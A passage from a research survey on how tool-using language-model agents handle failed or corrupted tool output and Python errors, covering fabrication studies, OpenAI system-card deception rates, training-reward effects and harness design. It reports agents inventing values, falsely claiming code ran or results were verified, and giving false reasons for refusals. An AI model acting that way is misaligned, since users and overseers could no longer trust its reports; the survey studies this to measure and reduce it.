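| 3 or more | 7.0% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 129 |

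Fabrication was less common further down the table, the opposite of what the pressure theory predicts, but this doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest. Partial and malformed data never cause a visible failure, so runs with those faults belong in the top row almost by definition. The published percentages imply 648 such runs, about 177 of them with fabricated answers. Without them, the top row has about 674 runs and a fabrication rate of roughly 14%, close to the 12% after two retries. Kaynar and colleagues likewise found rates between 11% and 15% after denied permissions and login errors, regardless of the number of retries.

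The runs where partial or malformed data did reach the agent provide better evidence for silent ingestion. In 554 of these 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether checking again helps.

A separate experiment kept the tasks, the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it said the data was unavailable. Honest failures stayed between 23% and 25% throughout, but the share of correct answers was 60.5% when agents were told the data was unavailable and 42.0% when they received partial data. Being told the data was unavailable probably made agents look for another source, while partial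 data gave them no reason to look. The effect was large for DeepSeek, which fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when told the data was unavailable. It was small for Llama-3.1-8B, at 37% compared with 33%.

Kaynar and colleagues also removed the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so honest failures must have fallen from 37.1% to about 28.9%. Written reasoning made these agents more likely to admit a failure, but no more likely to recover from it.

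*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found a similar lack of scrutiny when the agent's tool call contained a wrong but valid value. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call, such as London with Manchester, so that the call could run normally and return data for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs the agent was right without the change and wrong with it, and in 157 of those it never repeated the call with the right value. A Python loop with the wrong upper limit is a comparable failure, since it also runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

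### When the tool is the only source

Sethi and colleagues measured what a model tells the user when it has no way to get the answer. Each of their 1,024 items is a request for one exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank account balance. The harness forces the model to call a tool, and every call returns the same unusable reply, so retrying can't help.

Suppose the tool reports success but returns `#Zx!!` as the balance. Sethi and colleagues sort the possible responses into four labels:

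- An honest report explains that the service returned an unreadable value, so the model can't give the balance.
- An unfaithful refusal also withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances.
- A hedged response passes on `#Zx!!` with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or passes on `#Zx!!` as if it were the balance.

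They count fabrications and unfaithful refusals together as dishonest. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, now older Google model. The deployment prompt, written to resemble an operator's instructions, required the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The main results cover 688 items. They exclude the other 336 because those questions fell outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal on those grounds could be true.

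Under the deployment prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool signalled the failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, deployment prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Server error (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Redacted value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
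| Outdated value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Output cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |

Each row covers 86 items, so under the deployment prompt the model gave no dishonest responses in 172 signalled failures. Across the six rows with unsignalled failures, the average rate of dishonest responses was 18.8%. The rates were highest where text such as `[REDACTED]` appeared in place of the value and the model could simply pass it on.

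Truncated output had the lowest unsignalled rate here, although partial data had the highest rate in the study by Kaynar and colleagues. The rates differed because of what was cut. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, which left nothing to report. The sales table was missing rows, but the agent could still compute a total from those that remained. A list of results printed by Python is more like the table, because it can still look complete when it stops early.

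Only one of 5,111 responses hedged by giving a value with a warning. If models behave the same way after failed code, a labeller will find few answers that only partly disclose the failure.

The neutral prompt omitted the instruction to rely on the tool, but 10.2% of responses were still dishonest. With a stricter version of the instruction, 12.1% were dishonest, a lower rate than with the original. For three other models, one from Google and two open models from OpenAI, fabrication was 6 to 17 percentage points higher with the deployment prompt than with the neutral prompt. The wording of the prompt therefore has some effect, but this model also fabricated without the instruction.

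Sethi and colleagues also read the built-in prompts of nine widely used frameworks for building agents. None included instructions for handling a tool that returns an error or an unusable result. They tested three of these prompts unchanged and found dishonesty rates of 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI, which has the most strongly worded requirement for a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI rates come from a simpler test in which the model responded to a recorded tool result, so they aren't directly comparable with the smolagents rate or the other rates. Both studies also tested remedies, including a monitor, an honesty prompt and a required status line.

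Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, labelled the responses, and only one person checked its labels, on a sample of 30. Labelling errors could not easily explain the difference between zero and 45%, but smaller differences between rows, such as 14.0% versus 18.6%, are less certain.

### Why visible errors gave different results

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs with visible errors, such as timeouts and denied permissions. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after signalled errors under the deployment prompt. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

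Differences between the models probably explain part of the gap. In the payload experiment, DeepSeek never fabricated after an explicit denial, but Llama-3.1-8B did in a third of runs. The DeepSeek result agrees with the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The other study's tasks also leave more room for error. Sethi and colleagues ask one question that one tool should answer, so a model that sees an error can only report it or make something up. In the other study, an agent may notice the error, switch to another file as the task intends, and then add up the wrong column. The judge would label that answer fabricated, even though the agent neither ignored the error nor invented a number. The published rates after visible errors therefore combine dishonest reports with failed workarounds.

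The zero is encouraging for someone building a system, but it shows only that a fairly small model can reliably report an explicit error when the error is the only result. A model might still fail to mention a traceback that appeared ten steps before its answer.

### When the model can work out the answer itself

The model could not work out the missing value by hand in either study, because reasoning cannot recover the balance of a fictional account or the rows missing from a sales table. But when code fails on a math problem, the problem statement often contains everything needed, so the model can count or calculate in prose, and its answer may be right.

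This makes reporting harder to judge. In the constructed example, a model could reach 70 without its program and still produce an answer that falsely credits the program with counting the values. Kaynar and colleagues would label that answer correct, because they compare it with the known result. Sethi and colleagues' four labels don't cover this case, because they assume that the model has no valid way to supply the value. Labeling failed code therefore requires checking both whether the number is right and whether the model's description of how it got the number is true.

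It is unclear whether being able to work by hand makes a model's reports more or less honest. The model has less need to invent a value, but it can also easily produce a plausible answer without mentioning the error, and a reader can't detect the omission from the answer alone. The zero for signalled errors may therefore be too low for tracebacks.

### Claims about code that never ran

Models sometimes report the result of a tool that never ran. Gurram measured how often 13 models did this with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% of runs for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

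The harness caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no executed tool call, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same text. The harness read the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the user received the result that the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% through a standard function-calling interface. Code can also go unexecuted when its stop marker is missing, so a labeller should check the execution log before concluding that a model chose to skip a computation.

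Judging only the final answer can hide these problems. On the same 306 runs without an injected error, Gurram gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% when looking for words from a reference text in its answers, but 5.6% when checking the calls and values against the tools' actual outputs.

Gurram also ran a pilot with real tools, including a Python interpreter, in which four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks. They gave confident answers without any successful tool call in 11.6% of runs, compared with 13.8% when the tools were simulated. Some of those answers may have been correct, since the tasks included general questions and reasoning problems. Gurram has withdrawn several claims in earlier versions of this preprint, so figures quoted from those versions may no longer be valid.

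A faulty harness can't explain every case. After losing its sandbox, the 4-billion-parameter model made up program outputs in its own prose. Halstead and Westover describe a prompt given to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that contained code, a request for its result, and a firm instruction to carry out the algorithm exactly. They present the response as an example of a model claiming to have done a task beyond its abilities, and they argue that its chain of thought reveals intentional deception. This is one example, but the request closely resembles what a model faces when it can't run its own program.

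### Broken tools in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on tests run before the model's release, states that the company's earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or tasks it had completed. Earlier models also invented information when a tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't do the task.

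OpenAI then tested the models with broken browsing tools and with coding tasks that contained an obstacle they couldn't overcome. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the next two models.

| Model | Deceptive with a broken browsing tool | Deceptive on impossible coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
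| o3 | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.1% | 25.6% |

The large improvement came with GPT-5, and the rate for broken tools barely changed after that. GPT-5.2's higher rate on coding tasks may overstate its dishonesty, because when a task didn't match the existing code, the model often tried to build the whole project from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

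Even a much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't always report a visible error honestly. In the GPT-5.2 version of the browsing test, every call returned an error, and the model failed to report this honestly about 9% of the time. This may be because a model can often recall something relevant when browsing fails, much as it can calculate by hand when Python fails. OpenAI doesn't give a breakdown that would test this.

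Deception was rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in samples of ChatGPT traffic and flagged 7.7% of responses from GPT-5.1 and 1.6% from GPT-5.2 as deceptive. These rates cover several kinds of deception, including false statements about which tools the model ran or what they returned, and OpenAI gave no separate rate for that kind. Most conversations contain no failed tool, so the percentages don't measure how often a failure leads to a false report.

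These models are no longer OpenAI's newest. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), researchers had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and checked the result for deception. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and reports some rates higher than GPT-5.4's and some lower. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms.

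OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case closer to an abandoned computation. In a simulation of internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. OpenAI lists this among the model's misaligned actions. One incident can't show how often this happens, but a false claim of verification in a research document could mislead many readers.

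The required format of the answer can also discourage an honest report. When OpenAI asked models about images that it had removed, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 54% of the time if the prompt allowed a flexible reply and 88.8% of the time if it required a strict format, such as only an integer. The format made little difference to GPT-5.1, which answered about 34% of the time in both conditions. Competition mathematics often requires a strict format. Every AIME answer, for example, is an integer. An application that accepts only an integer leaves the model no place to report that its code failed.

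## Why models drop the computation instead of repairing it

After a traceback, a model can rewrite the code or go straight to an answer. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models skip the repair, but the evidence is indirect. The relevant experiments vary training data, rewards, limits or hints, and none counts repairs after a Python error. Other evidence comes from transcripts, which rarely show why a model did what it did.

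| Possible cause | How it would lead to an abandoned computation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an answer before it runs code | The run only confirms the answer, so an error seems to cost nothing | Mostly transcripts, plus an experiment on training examples |
| Training rewards only the final answer | Attempts that drop the code and still answer correctly become more likely | The arithmetic of the training method, and experiments that point both ways |
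| The prompt demands an answer, or runs and tokens run out | The model has to answer before it can finish a repair | Experiments on prompts and limits, but not after code errors |
| The model misjudges what went wrong | Its repairs fail, and it stops trying | An experiment with hints, on tools in general |
| The model can predict in prose what code would print | Skipping the run looks safe | Accuracy tests, but no test of the decision itself |

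### The answer comes before the code

Hwang and colleagues observe that models which alternate prose and code often finish the derivation in prose and then run code to confirm it. Sometimes the prose sets out the whole algorithm and the code repeats it. In both cases, running the code adds nothing new, so a model that hits an error loses only a check. They give examples of this pattern but don't count how often it occurs.

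*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar habits in DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The model works through a calculation in text before writing any code ("delayed code computation") and recalculates Python's results by hand ("code result distrust"). To create better training examples, the researchers inserted hints into the model's reasoning on 30 AIME problems. They suggested Python when the model began a long manual calculation, and told it not to doubt Python's arithmetic when it began to recheck a result. On one 2023 problem this saved about 5,000 tokens, and the answer was still correct. Much of the hand calculation was therefore unnecessary, although this doesn't show what the model would have done after an error.

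Some models even reject the results of code that ran successfully. In an audit of more than 32,000 cases, *When to Trust Tools?* found that the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result in 40% to 60% of wrong attempts. In more than half of the conflicts, the model went with its own reasoning. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The code returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning. Errors of this kind, where the model ignored a correct output, made up at least 15% of all errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. A model that rejects the result of a successful run will probably do little to repair a failed one.

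The same researchers tested a remedy. They measured the model's confidence in its code from the probabilities it gave to each token. If confidence was high, they inserted an instruction to accept the result, and otherwise an instruction to rethink. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. For some models, much of the gain came from one test set. SimpleTIR-7B improved from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on the other four. Misplaced distrust therefore lowers accuracy, but the experiment concerns results that Python returned, so it doesn't show how models respond to a traceback.

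Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, can make the habit worse. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure during this training called "interaction collapse", in which the model no longer keeps using tools across many turns. Instead, it returns to long reasoning in prose, followed by a trivial check in code.

ASTER compares several versions of one 4-billion-parameter model that differed in the examples they learned from before reinforcement learning. The version with no examples gradually came to use tools very little. In the version that learned from ReTool's examples, most of which contain one or two tool calls, tool use rose at first and then dropped. The version that learned from ASTER's own examples, which include many more long exchanges with the interpreter, kept using tools heavily and was the most accurate.

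In a further comparison, training on 4,000 examples with at least nine tool calls each led to higher accuracy than training on 22,000 examples with at most one. This is good evidence that the tendency to treat code as a final check comes partly from training examples. But Zhang, He and colleagues measured tool calls and accuracy, so we don't know how much of the difference came from repairing failed code.

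Having an answer before the code fails can't explain every abandoned computation. In the *PruneTIR* example, Qwen3-8B had no answer when its code for counting intersections failed, and it assumed 16 only afterward. In the constructed AIME example, the model also turned to algebra after the NameError.

A direct test of whether a model relies on its code would change what the code returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes such a test for models that zoom in on images. It replaces every tool result with a corrupted one and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the tool. The same design would work for Python. It might also reveal whether calling a tool makes the model more confident in its earlier guess regardless of the result, a problem the paper describes. If this happens with code, even an aborted run could make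 the model more confident in a wrong answer.

### Rewards that depend only on the answer

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Many systems use an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. For attempt $g$ with reward $r^{(g)}$, it calculates an advantage:

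$$A^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the text the model wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and hits a NameError in all of them. In three attempts it abandons the code, counts by hand and answers correctly. In two it abandons the code and answers incorrectly. In the other three it tries to repair the code, runs into further errors and also ends with a wrong answer. Three of the eight rewards are 1, so

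$$\mu = \frac{3}{8} = 0.375, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$$

The three correct attempts each get an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and the five wrong ones each get $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. Training therefore makes the three attempts that abandoned the computation and answered correctly more likely, and all three repair attempts less likely. If one of those repairs began with a correct diagnosis of the NameError, training makes that diagnosis less likely too.

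GRPO reinforces whichever approach succeeds more often on the problem at hand, so it doesn't always favour giving up. On average, the five attempts that abandoned the code got +0.46 and the three repairs got −0.77. If all three repairs had succeeded, the mean reward would have been 0.75, and the averages would have been −0.35 for abandoning the code and +0.58 for repairing it. A model is most likely to learn to abandon code if it repairs badly and trains on problems it can often solve by hand.

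Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, make a related argument about when tool calls receive no positive signal. They trained models that work with images and text and can use Python, web search and an image zoom. The models called a tool in only 20% to 35% of attempts. Among questions where a model used a tool at least once, all the attempts with a tool failed on about 40% of questions, and all the attempts without one failed on about 25%.

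When every attempt that uses a tool fails, training can't reinforce the tool calls. They get a negative advantage if some attempt without a tool succeeded, and zero advantage if every attempt failed, because each reward then equals the mean.

The gap between 40% and 25% may partly reflect group size, because fewer attempts used tools and a small group is more likely to fail completely by chance. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25% of the time, while six would all fail less than 2% of the time. The training signal is the same either way. But Kang and colleagues compare using a tool with not using one, so their results apply only by analogy to the choice between repairing code and abandoning it.

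Other evidence suggests that the outcome reward alone is not to blame. Hwang and colleagues used this reward to train ThinC-4B. Before reinforcement learning, the model reached the correct answer in 42.9% of the trajectories whose first code block failed. Reinforcement learning raised this by more than 20 percentage points. Most of these recoveries probably involved working code, since nearly all of ThinC-4B's answers appear in its code output. Cheng and colleagues also rewarded only correct answers, but they chose training problems that were too hard to solve by reasoning in text alone. Tool use remained stable when they started with a suitable model.

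Rewarding tool use directly didn't solve the problem either. Zhang, He and colleagues trained one version that was rewarded only if it used a tool and answered correctly. Tool use rose at first, but the model often went back to shallow checks. The reward could still explain this, because a single trivial call was enough to meet the tool-use condition, and the model could then be rewarded for an answer it had worked out by hand.

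The training examples used before reinforcement learning may also contribute. ThinC and ASTER both kept only examples in which every code block ran without an error, so their models saw no repairs at that stage. ThinC-4B's 42.9% came after training on those examples, so a model can evidently recover from some errors without demonstrations of repair, though we can't tell whether demonstrations would have raised the figure.

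### Prompts, call limits and tokens

Sometimes the harness forces the model to drop the computation. Li and colleagues limited the number of tool calls the model could make during reinforcement learning. Once it reached the limit, the harness told it to continue without Python, so it had to abandon the computation if its code was still failing. A system prompt that tells the model to simulate a failed calculation has the same effect.

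Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a model uses code. When Li and colleagues began DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with a sentence suggesting several Python calls, the rate at which it used code rose from 50% to 90% on a set of 100 problems. They didn't test whether a similar sentence after a traceback would make the model return to its code.

Prompts also affect what a model reports. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest responses about tenfold. But no retry could succeed in that study, so the result isn't evidence about repair.

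The limit on tool calls during training also matters. Zhang, He and colleagues trained one version of their model with at most 10 tool calls per attempt and another with at most 50. With 256 calls allowed at test time, the 50-call version scored 83.0% and the 10-call version scored 77.7%, but the 10-call version did better under a tight limit. Models seem to adapt to the limit they were trained with, so one trained with a low limit might abandon a failed computation even when it has plenty of calls left. This is a guess from accuracy figures, because the comparison doesn't count abandoned computations.

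Running out of attempts is probably not the main cause, however. By the earlier calculation from Bai and colleagues' data, at least about 200 of the 487 responses that ended on a failed block probably had runs left. Extra attempts also helped only modestly in an experiment with other tools. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 multi-step tasks in which tools misbehave but a correct answer remains reachable. On a sample of 200 tasks, letting five models continue for ten more rounds after failing raised success by only 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

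### Misjudging what went wrong

Telling the models what was wrong helped much more than giving them ten extra rounds. When Tian and colleagues briefly described the fault to the models after a failure, success rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%.

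This experiment gives the clearest result of any on these possible causes, because it separates the effect of information from that of extra attempts. The gain would probably be smaller for Python errors, since a traceback already gives the error and the line. Some of the faults in the experiment were hard to see, such as a renamed field or a value in different units, so the hint revealed something the tool had not reported.

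After the first failed call, the models in this study retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Of the attempts that ended in failure, 48.6% involved many further calls that didn't solve the problem, while 26.7% ended early or with an invalid answer. A poor diagnosis can therefore lead a model to make many useless calls as well as to give up.

*Failure as a Process* describes similar behaviour in command-line coding agents, based on people's reading of 1,184 failed runs. In 24% of these runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after recovery became impossible. In one run, the agent tried to create a shared directory with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The error was that `sudo` was not found, meaning it wasn't installed, but the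 agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory in the wrong place.

Misreading an error message was rarely the decisive mistake. The annotators attributed 4.4% of the failed runs to the agent misreading an error or other output, 30.7% to an assumption it never checked, and 24.0% to a lack of necessary knowledge. A clearer message would help with only some of these failures.

Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where annotators judged that the agent could no longer recover. The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause. This is plausible, but the timing partly follows from how they defined that point. Annotators placed it in hindsight, at the step after which no recovery succeeded, and an agent that has begun to invent results has usually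 stopped trying to recover.

### Predicting the output without running the code

A model can also read a program and work out in prose what it would print. If these predictions are usually right, answering without fixing the failed code may look like a small risk.

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, tested how accurate such predictions are. They collected 427 short programs from two sets of coding problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. For each program they chose five ordinary inputs, five extreme but valid ones, and two invalid ones that should raise an error. Four reasoning models predicted what the program would do with each input: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model, which is named as o4-mini in some parts of the paper and GPT-4o in others.

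Accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the problem set and the type of input. The models made nearly twice as many mistakes on extreme inputs as on ordinary ones. Going by the published counts, almost half of their mistakes on valid inputs were computation errors, such as faulty arithmetic or miscounting. Gemini evaluated $2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2$ as 9 instead of 8, and the error carried through the rest of its calculation. In another case it counted 96 elements in a list of 100. Models sometimes traced a program correctly and then reported the wrong final value. A tool that the researchers gave the models corrected 58% of the computation errors.

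A solution that relies on several predictions can often be wrong even if each prediction is usually right. Claude correctly predicted about 90% of the outputs for ordinary inputs to the LiveCodeBench programs. If a solution needed five such predictions and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

The risk after a failed run is probably even higher than in these tests, where the programs averaged 8 to 12 lines and those with valid inputs ran correctly. A model whose code has crashed has to predict the output of a working program it hasn't yet written. Programs for competition problems also often check thousands of cases. The loops in the constructed example go through 4,950 pairs, too many for a model to trace reliably in prose.

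Other experiments suggest that imagining a program's execution is a poor substitute for running it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests models on reasoning tasks unlike those they trained on. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers withdrew the interpreter but kept the program and its output in view. They then gave the model examples for the next step and let it revise its prediction up to three times. Reflection and revision brought little benefit. The 4-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained only on tool use ran out of tokens on 44% of its BeyondAIME attempts when it had to simulate code in prose, compared with none before the training.

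The accuracy figures make it plausible that models abandon short programs because they expect to predict the output correctly, but none of this evidence shows that this is the reason. One could test it by making the failed programs easier or harder to trace without running them, then checking whether the model abandons the easier ones more often.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the decision to call a tool in a model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates while processing text. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) first tested six models without tools to see which tasks they got wrong. A simple classifier could then predict these tasks from the activations before the model wrote anything. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So when a model is about to work something out by hand, its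 activations may already contain a signal that it will fail, even if the signal doesn't change what the model does.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, even before the models had written any reasoning. The researchers then changed the models' activations to push them away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, this stopped 11% to 58% of the calls, depending on the model and the test. A similar push in an unrelated direction changed no decisions. When a push changed the decision, the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Pushed towards a tool call, the model wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the right action.

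This weakens the evidence from transcripts. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with large sets of tools, describes "strategic defeatism", in which models explain away a failure instead of trying another route. The model may have already settled on giving up and then produced the explanation to justify it. For example, Qwen3-8B cited symmetry as its reason for assuming 16, but we can't tell whether that reasoning led to the guess.

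Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, come closest to the situation after a failed run, because they also tested decisions in the middle of long conversations. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", so that the model called a tool for one and answered directly for the other. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a vector that they could add to the model's activations or subtract from them. In customer-service conversations with thousands of tokens of history, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made. Adding it led to a tool call in 70.0% of the cases where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

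Gong and colleagues also found that instructions about tools in the prompt give the model a default tendency to call one. Words such as "discuss" suppress this tendency by activating internal features that mark a tool as unnecessary. An answer already worked out by hand might activate the same features, which would explain why a model doesn't repair its code. Gong and colleagues didn't test this, and neither they nor Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the decision right after an error. Researchers could study it by adding the vector just after a traceback and counting how often the model then repairs the failed block.

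## Writing the error message the model reads

Anyone who writes a harness controls every word the model reads after its code fails, whereas few developers can edit a model's activations. The harness's author chooses which failures to report, how much of the traceback to keep, whether to suggest a next step, and where in the conversation to put the message.

### Making hidden failures visible

A model can't repair a failure that isn't signalled to it. Unsignalled failures also lead to false answers. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, nearly all dishonest responses followed one.

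Code can hide its own failures. Suppose the model in the constructed AIME example had written its second block like this:

```python
def count_values():
    try:
        return len(values)
    except Exception:
        return 0

print(count_values())
```

As before, `len(values)` raises a NameError, but the `except` clause catches it and the function returns its default, so the interpreter outputs `0` with no traceback. A count of 0 is suspicious, but if the function had added up a hundred cases and counted each failed case as 0, the total might be only slightly too low, and nothing in the output would show why.

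A developer can tell the model not to catch errors this way, and can also check the code before running it. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and video by writing Python. The agent's harness parses each block of code and rejects unsafe operations, such as reading files. A similar check could flag `except` clauses that return a default. Python can also notify the harness of each exception, even one the code catches. The harness could list these exceptions below the output, but would have to leave out the many that libraries raise and catch in normal operation.

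SpatialClaw also raises errors that Python would not. Each result that covers several video frames includes the frame numbers. If the model combines an object's outline from one frame with 3D positions from another, the harness raises an exception that names the mismatched frames. Without this check, the code would run and return a plausible measurement of the wrong thing.

Empty output is easier to fix. This block counts the values correctly but never prints the count:

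```python
values = {a + b + a*b for a in range(1, 100) for b in range(a + 1, 101) if a + b + a*b <= 100}
len(values)
```

A notebook would display 70, but a plain Python process prints nothing, and the model may receive an empty string. In this case, the harness in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) returns a message that the cell "has been executed but returned no output". It also puts errors and ordinary output in differently named tags, so the model can't mistake one for the other. A harness that shortens long output should include a notice that it has done so, since partial data led to the most fabrication in the study by Kaynar and colleagues.

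Values that have the right form but are wrong need a different check. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, learn rules from successful runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a returned field always matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a warning. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail during multi-step tasks. On the harder tasks, it flagged 79.6% of hidden faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of clean results. Detection fell to 46% for kinds of fault the rules didn't cover. The approach suits tools that return the same kind of record many times, but not a program written for one competition problem, because there are no earlier runs to learn from.

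### How much of the traceback to keep

A Python traceback lists every function call that was active when the error occurred, including calls inside the harness. The model didn't write the harness and can't change it. A constructed example for the NameError might look like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/harness/worker.py", line 212, in run_block
    exec(compiled, namespace)
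  File "main.py", line 1, in <module>
    print(len(values))
NameError: name 'values' is not defined
```

Cho and colleagues trim a failed step in three ways before the model sees it again. They reduce the traceback to the exception type, its message and the line of code that failed, which here would leave something like:

```
NameError: name 'values' is not defined
  line 1: print(len(values))
```

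SpatialClaw also removes any code after the failing line, because it never ran, and replaces the model's reasoning for that step with a short summary. This keeps one failure from filling the context, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. SpatialClaw reached an average accuracy of 59.9% on 20 benchmarks, 11.2 points above an earlier agent, but the comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this trimming.

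Removing the code that never ran makes sense in SpatialClaw because its sandbox is stateful, so the lines left in the conversation are the ones whose variables still exist. In a stateless sandbox, those variables are gone too, and the same trimming could mislead the model about what it can reuse.

Trimming the description of the error itself would be a mistake. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) found that coding agents repaired fewer programs when they received less detailed type errors.

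Some harnesses add information, such as the values of variables. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain why this should help more with wrong answers than with crashes. They treat the fault as one unknown line $L$ among $n$ candidates. If every line is equally likely, finding the fault takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information, or 5 bits for 32 lines. A test that reports only pass or fail provides at most one bit. If $b$ is that verdict, $y$ the value the program returned and $\tau$ the full record of its variables, then

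$$I(L; b) \le I(L; y) \le I(L; \tau)$$

where $I(L; \cdot)$ is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces uncertainty about $L$. A crash usually happens close to the fault, so its traceback already provides much of the location. When a program runs but returns a wrong value, the fault could be anywhere.

The inequality limits what feedback can contain, but a model may not be able to use all of it. Adnan and Kuhn tested this on programs by four Qwen2.5 models that still failed a test after five repair attempts. They wrote the variables' values next to the lines that produced them and let the models try again. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, there were 1,014 such failures. The models fixed 299 of them with values from one failing test, but only 261 with values from every failing test. Six fresh attempts without feedback fixed 227. (The 299 repairs are 29.5% of the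 failures, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%.)

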